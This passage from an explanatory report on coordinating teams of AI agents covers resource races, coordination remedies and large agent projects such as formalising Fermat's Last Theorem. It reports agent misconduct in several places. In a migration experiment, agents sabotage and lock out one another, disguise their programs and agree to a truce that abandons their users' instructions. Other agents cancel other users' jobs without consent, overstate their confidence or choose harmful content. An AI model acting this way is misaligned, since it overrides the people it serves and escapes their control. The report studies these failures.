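Rank rewards can also encourage exaggeration. Agents studied by Zhou and colleagues, for example, overstated their confidence to win one of two places. Whether ranking makes agents behave badly in other ways is less clear. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content to post on online forums, and lost points if several of them picked the same forum in one round. The two agents that chose harmful content most often finished last, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Harmful choices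 therefore generally did not help these agents rank higher, and the agents might have made the same choices without a ranking.

### Three languages for one program

The third source of races is a mistake in how the organisation assigns work. Anthropic told three copies of a model to migrate the same program, one to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes.

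The agents quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They undid one another's work, blocked one another's access and disguised their own programs. Every model tested did this, but the conflicts ended differently:

- Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement.
- Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.
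- With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In some of these, an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. Agents could stop escalating when they understood that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. But more capable models weren't always more restrained. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before settling the conflict.

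A truce can also leave the organisation without what it asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to build all three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed this partly because it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that suited it. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, objects that the agents had taken over the users' right to decide what counted as success. The fastest program might have been a good choice, but one of the users might have needed Go because the staff who would maintain the program knew that language.

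Better local objectives can't resolve this kind of race, because the organisation never decided which outcome it wanted. G is incomplete, so the first of the five conditions has failed. The experiment is a poor guide to how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and, according to the commentary, full administrative control of the machines. All the models were versions of Claude.

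### When copies choose alike

Copies of one model with similar instructions often respond to the same situation in the same way, whereas people's responses usually vary. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. More than half of another group, asked to create something impressive, built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, the agents talked, settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same moment.

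Identical reasoning can turn a small misjudgement into a large one. In the crowding example, suppose the 20 agents are copies that reason identically and choose at the same time. Either they all use the queue, and by the formula G is −200, or they all stay away and G is 0. If each agent instead uses the queue with a probability of one quarter, independently of the others, five use it on average. The average G is then 21.25, which is 85% of the best result, and the agents do not need to exchange any messages.

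*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a similar problem with 50 agents that ran on one small GPT model. In every round, each agent chose one of two identical roads. Travel on a road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers varied what they told the agents each day.

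| Daily message | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

If every agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, better than with any of the messages.

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road because they expected everyone else to move to the other. When 47 agents were on the crowded road, each trip took 95 minutes, and any one agent could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. They rarely did, even in 100-round runs. Switching would have served their own travel-time objective, so this failure came from their predictions of what others would do.

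Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less after the warning, but they didn't converge on one road in the same way. Neither did the GPT agents with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Groups of people who saw the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

Giving agents different information shortened the average trip. In groups of 20, warning five agents while the rest saw only yesterday's times reduced it from 71 minutes to 65, but warning all 20 raised it to 95. The five warned agents avoided the road that too many of the others would have chosen.

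In the El Farol bar problem, people enjoy a bar only if it isn't too full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that even simple agents can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies differ. Variety doesn't always help, though. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, independent random choices overloaded it least and identical agents that learned from experience overloaded it most. When it could serve more than half, varied agents that learned did best. The language models were tiny, and software outside them turned their predictions into choices, so the exact capacity at which the best approach changes may not apply to current agents.

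Reasoning alike helps agents when they need to match, as with the shared data format. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to settle on the same option, which raises their joint score in such games. When they need to choose differently, knowing that they are identical can make things worse, because it gives them no way to decide who does what. An organisation can solve this by numbering its agents and letting the first five use the queue.

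### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what happens when several people share a resource through AI agents. They compared a coordinator, which was one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments:

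- Researchers' agents shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs.
- Developers' agents shared one or two test machines and had to merge changes to a program before a release deadline.
- Patients' agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, and had to rebook the routine patients they displaced.
- Personal assistants placed a group food order or made a group booking in which one person had a particular request.

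All but the three merging scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

The coordinator did better in every environment. The table shows the share of the best achievable value for the first two environments and the share of urgent cases handled successfully for the clinic.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
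| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal-assistant environment, the coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team. Teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse on the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

These agents served users with different goals, so the study is better evidence about sharing resources than about dividing one objective. The merging task is closer to work inside one organisation, because each agent's notes included an instruction to help get the most valuable set of changes into the release. The coordinator also had every request in one context, so part of its lead may come from better information.

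Little of the loss looks like a race. With the shared token budget, many agents did nothing, and the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Larger teams also spent more of their tokens on jobs that never finished. This does resemble the crowded queue, because agents start jobs without getting enough tokens to finish them. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents were too reluctant to take a shared resource, and often booked an urgent patient on a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment.

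GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on the token budget, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. If one organisation owns all the jobs, cancelling a colleague's low-value job can be the right decision, but it should be clear which agent may make that decision.

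### Which fixes worked where

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to repair the teams, and found that each environment needed something different.

On the token budget, teams with a lead agent that had no jobs of its own beat teams without one at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams still didn't. This held whether the lead controlled all the jobs or could only give advice.

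Having a lead agent did not by itself help when agents had to merge changes. In the hardest scenario, four changes together needed 130 minutes on the single test machine, but only 105 were available, so the best plan left one out. The table shows how much of the best plan's value each arrangement achieved.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
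| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team whose agents know the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, with the lead dropping the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

Sonnet 5 agents needed an order of priority and also needed to know that the last change was out, so that its agent would stop using the test machine. Opus 5 agents did very well with the order alone. The comparison with the coordinator favours teams that received the priorities, because the coordinator had to infer them from the users' messages. Most of the arrangements with a stated order ran only five times per scenario, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

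Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent at the clinic clearer rules, telling it to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information that arrived through other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than the rates for both coordinators.

The personal assistants had a simpler problem. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often paid before the request had entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. With no change, 45.5% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, and letting only a lead place the order barely raised this, to 47.4%. Blocking payment in software until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1% for Opus 5, and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5.

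### Choosing between the remedies

A charge requires the least information, because the organisation needs to know how much harm a user does but not how valuable each agent's work is. If the jobs differ in value, the agents with the most to gain will pay and the others will stay away. But this works only if agents respond to what an option is worth to them, and the GPT agents on the crowded road ignored a saving of 69 minutes. In *MemeEconomy*, agents chose harmful content in 63.3% of cases after a penalty for an earlier post, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. Part of that gap probably arises because the agents that chose harmful content most often also received the most penalties. Even so, the result gives little reason to rely on charges alone.

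Quotas are safer for a flooded queue. Software that accepts one request per agent and makes each agent wait before trying again would have prevented most of the 2.4 million requests, and it would have needed no information about the jobs. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends such limits and argues that agents shouldn't be able to change them. However, equal quotas work badly for jobs that need large blocks of units. Splitting the 12 units equally between the two tasks that each needed 7 would have let neither finish.

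A lead can decide which large job to run, but it needs a basis for the decision. Anthropic's game-building teams did no better when a prompt named one agent chief executive. According to the commentary, the chief executive didn't help because it lacked real authority; it couldn't cancel work or control a budget. This can't be the whole explanation, because a lead that could only advise still helped the teams that shared a token budget. Those agents were told to follow its decisions, and dividing a budget is a much narrower task than designing a game.

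Stated priorities suit an organisation that already knows what matters most. They take a few lines of text and can work without a lead, but they should specify which agents stop when there isn't enough for everyone. They are also the natural remedy for contradictory instructions. One sentence naming the language would have prevented the migration conflict, whereas a charge for each edit would only have favoured the agent with the largest budget, and equal quotas would have let all three agents continue.

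An organisation won't notice every contradiction in advance, so an agent that finds another undoing its work needs a way to pause and ask a person which instruction stands. It also shouldn't have permission to lock the other agent out while it waits.

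## What large teams of AI agents have done

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those in other parts. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, but heat passes slowly between rooms. You can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature an hour from now.

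Work with this structure is easy to divide. In the earlier example of two agents with private signals, sharing all their information raised G by only 1% when the interaction between their tasks was q = 0.1. The largest AI teams of 2026 did best on jobs that were already nearly decomposable or that someone had made nearly decomposable.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians skip. This is normally very slow. *Prove2Me* (2026) mentions an earlier formalisation that took a community of specialists about 18 months, and a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, led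 by Kevin Buzzard, that has five years of funding.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

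The researchers then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, each linked to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement, find unproved statements that were ready to work on, or search for a result to reuse. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, still came from the failed attempts.

In November, as Martin describes, 1,000 agents formalised the theorem again, this time without the platform. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

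| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional advice on priorities | None |

Both teams built on earlier work. The September agents had Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), they also followed a published account of Wiles's argument from 1995, so mathematicians had already worked out the main steps.

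The November team received even more help. Its prompt listed 60 statements to prove, the final theorem and 59 milestones. The researchers also supplied the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the September agents had already proved. The lead agent still had to split up the work, but it didn't have to discover the milestones.

The second run was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens. The larger team doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the model was newer and the agents had more information at the start. Running 100 agents on the same list, each on its own machine, would show how much the other 900 added.

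### How a proof checker makes each part exact

On Prove2Me, an agent's local objective is to write a proof of one statement that Lean accepts. Suppose the statement is A:

1. An agent splits A into two smaller statements, B and C, and proves that A follows from them.
2. Other agents prove B and C, splitting them further if necessary.
3. The platform marks A as proved once it has accepted proofs of B and C.

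An agent proving A can use B without reading B's proof, so a long or clumsy proof of B has no effect on the proof of A. The two proofs interact only through the statement of B, so the job is nearly decomposable even though the final theorem rests on 29,511 proofs.

The checker guarantees that if agents prove every statement in the graph, and the statements fit together properly, the organisation has proved its theorem. But the local objectives are not strictly factored. If G is 1 when the whole proof is complete and 0 otherwise, proving any statement except the last leaves G unchanged.

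Checking the parts separately also limits how much work an error can waste. Simon made this point with a story about two watchmakers, one of whom built watches from stable subassemblies. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If a checker tests the proof only at the end, and any error means starting again, about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. If the checker tests each block of 10 steps, about 90% of blocks pass the first time, and a failure means redoing only those 10 steps. The whole proof then takes about 1,100 steps of work on average.

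Lean can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, so a bad division of the work could leave agents trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones this way. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at about 10:10 am, corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 pm. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing a case that it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

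The agents were not as good at judging how hard a part would be. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in just over two hours, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the difficult part. A lead that assigned agents based on such estimates could waste many agents.

Checking one part at a time can miss errors in how the parts fit together. If the proof of A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, each passes on its own, but neither A nor B has been proved. For this reason, when the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team to describe it only as awaiting an independent recheck. The team then recompiled every proof and built them all as a single project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one.

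The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made two of Lean's ways of running a program give different answers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this allowed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. It probably did not affect Anthropic's proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms and which a separately written checker also accepted.

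The agents' local objectives did not account for duplication across files. About two weeks after the September run, Claude assessed the result and reported that roughly two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeated one in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. When the team later updated Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

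An agent that writes its own copy of a lemma avoids searching for an existing one, but someone else has to maintain the extra copy. That extra maintenance is a spillover if the organisation wants a library that mathematicians can build on, but not if it only wants to know that the theorem is true. The November proof was a seventh as long as the September proof, so much of the September proof was probably unnecessary.

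### Searching for flaws

Searching for security flaws is nearly decomposable, because missing a flaw in one file doesn't spoil the search in another. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, 15 open-source projects to search and a forum for sharing what they learned. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on assigned sections of the code. All the agents in this table ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

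| | Coordinated team | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

Within the core code, Anthropic judged the team and the separate agents comparable in tokens per flaw found. The team appears three times as efficient overall, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Its advantage therefore came largely from choosing where to search, and an organisation could get some of the same benefit by assigning separate agents more of the code.

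Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, because the team and the separate agents found only 12 flaws in common. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so the team missed only nine of the 21.

Coordination may have helped in ways this comparison doesn't isolate. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such teams to overtake agents searching separately. The model also made a large difference, since a coordinated team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

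### Building a game

The parts of a game depend heavily on one another. A change to the combat rules can affect the map, the interface and how quickly a player progresses. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and the results were consistently poor. The games didn't run at a speed people could play, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference.

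The models handled shared code in different ways. In teams of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other's code. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing a fair amount of code.

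Keeping agents in separate files avoids conflicts, but it doesn't make the game nearly decomposable. The combat rules still affect the interface, and no agent works on both. Prove2Me also kept agents in separate files, but its agents could learn everything they needed to know about a part from its statement. An agent writing combat rules has no comparable way to learn whether they will suit another agent's map.

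Anthropic thinks the models had poor taste in games. If so, a single agent might have done no better, and poor coordination may not be the main reason the games were bad.

Agents can build large programs when they have a clear test of success. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor. A compiler's parts depend on one another, but an agent can check whether a change broke something by compiling a program and running it.

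Without such a test, a team may drift from its goal. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports on the AI Village, where 27 agents running on various models pursue open-ended goals. When the agents discussed how to use a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, one suggested a scavenger hunt. The agents kept adding ideas that each made sense given the earlier ones, and within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard.

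The Village agents also wrote detailed records that they rarely consulted, and kept relearning the same lessons. In the September Fermat run, agents used the shared graph to decide what to prove next, so they had a reason to keep reading it.

### What goes wrong in teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify such failures. The researchers collected more than 1,600 records of teams built with seven popular software frameworks. They read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, and human annotators largely agreed on how to apply these categories. They then used a language model to help label the larger collection.

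The 14 kinds fall into three groups. Buteau, in *Multi Agent Systems Fail Like Organizations*, gives the shares:

- System design accounts for 44.2% of failures. Examples include agents that ignore the task's specification, repeat steps or don't notice that they have finished.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%.
- Poor checking of results accounts for the remaining 23.5%.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of tasks and that adding a check against the high-level objective improved results by 15.6%. This supports the earlier advice to check finished work against the original request.

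The shares don't show how many failures came from dividing the work, because a single agent can also repeat a step or ignore an instruction. The failure rates are out of date too, since they were measured on models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links failures in forecasting tasks to how the team of agents was organised. In one case, agents that criticised each other's answers dropped a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, but they suggest that an organisation can partly predict how a team of agents will fail from how the team is set up.

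*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in a way that could help detect problems early. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same failures occur in teams that succeed.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team can beat a single agent just by using more compute. Suppose one agent solves a task 40% of the time, and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer. Four independent attempts would then succeed 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. Running the single agent four times would therefore be better than using a team of four that succeeds 70% of the time, even though the team beats a single attempt.

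Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to compare teams and single agents fairly by giving both the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for two of the four team designs. In the design in the last column, agents did not communicate, and a program joined their outputs.

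| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead | Agents without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but some gains and losses were very large. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide because the steps depend on one another. A single agent built a wall in three turns, while a team had one agent look up the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third build it.

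Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is imprecise because it is the ratio of two estimated effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also has exceptions, such as office tasks, where a single agent scored 63% and agents that discussed the work as equals scored 66%.

Even this comparison doesn't fully equalise token use. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so the single agent may be more efficient where the table shows a tie. They also cite a figure of 15 times as many tokens from Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, but Anthropic was comparing its teams with ordinary chats rather than with a single agent doing the same research.

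The results may not hold for the largest teams. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, used models from 2025 or earlier, and ran each set-up on only 20 of the software and command-line tasks. A stronger model will score above 45% on more of today's tasks, leaving less for a team to add, but organisations will also give it harder jobs.

The two proofs show that large teams can do this work, but not that they need fewer tokens than a single agent, because nobody has published a single-agent attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem with the same token budget. Teams and single agents also differ in speed. The November agents worked for a combined 28,700 hours, and one agent working at their average pace would have needed more than three years to do as much.
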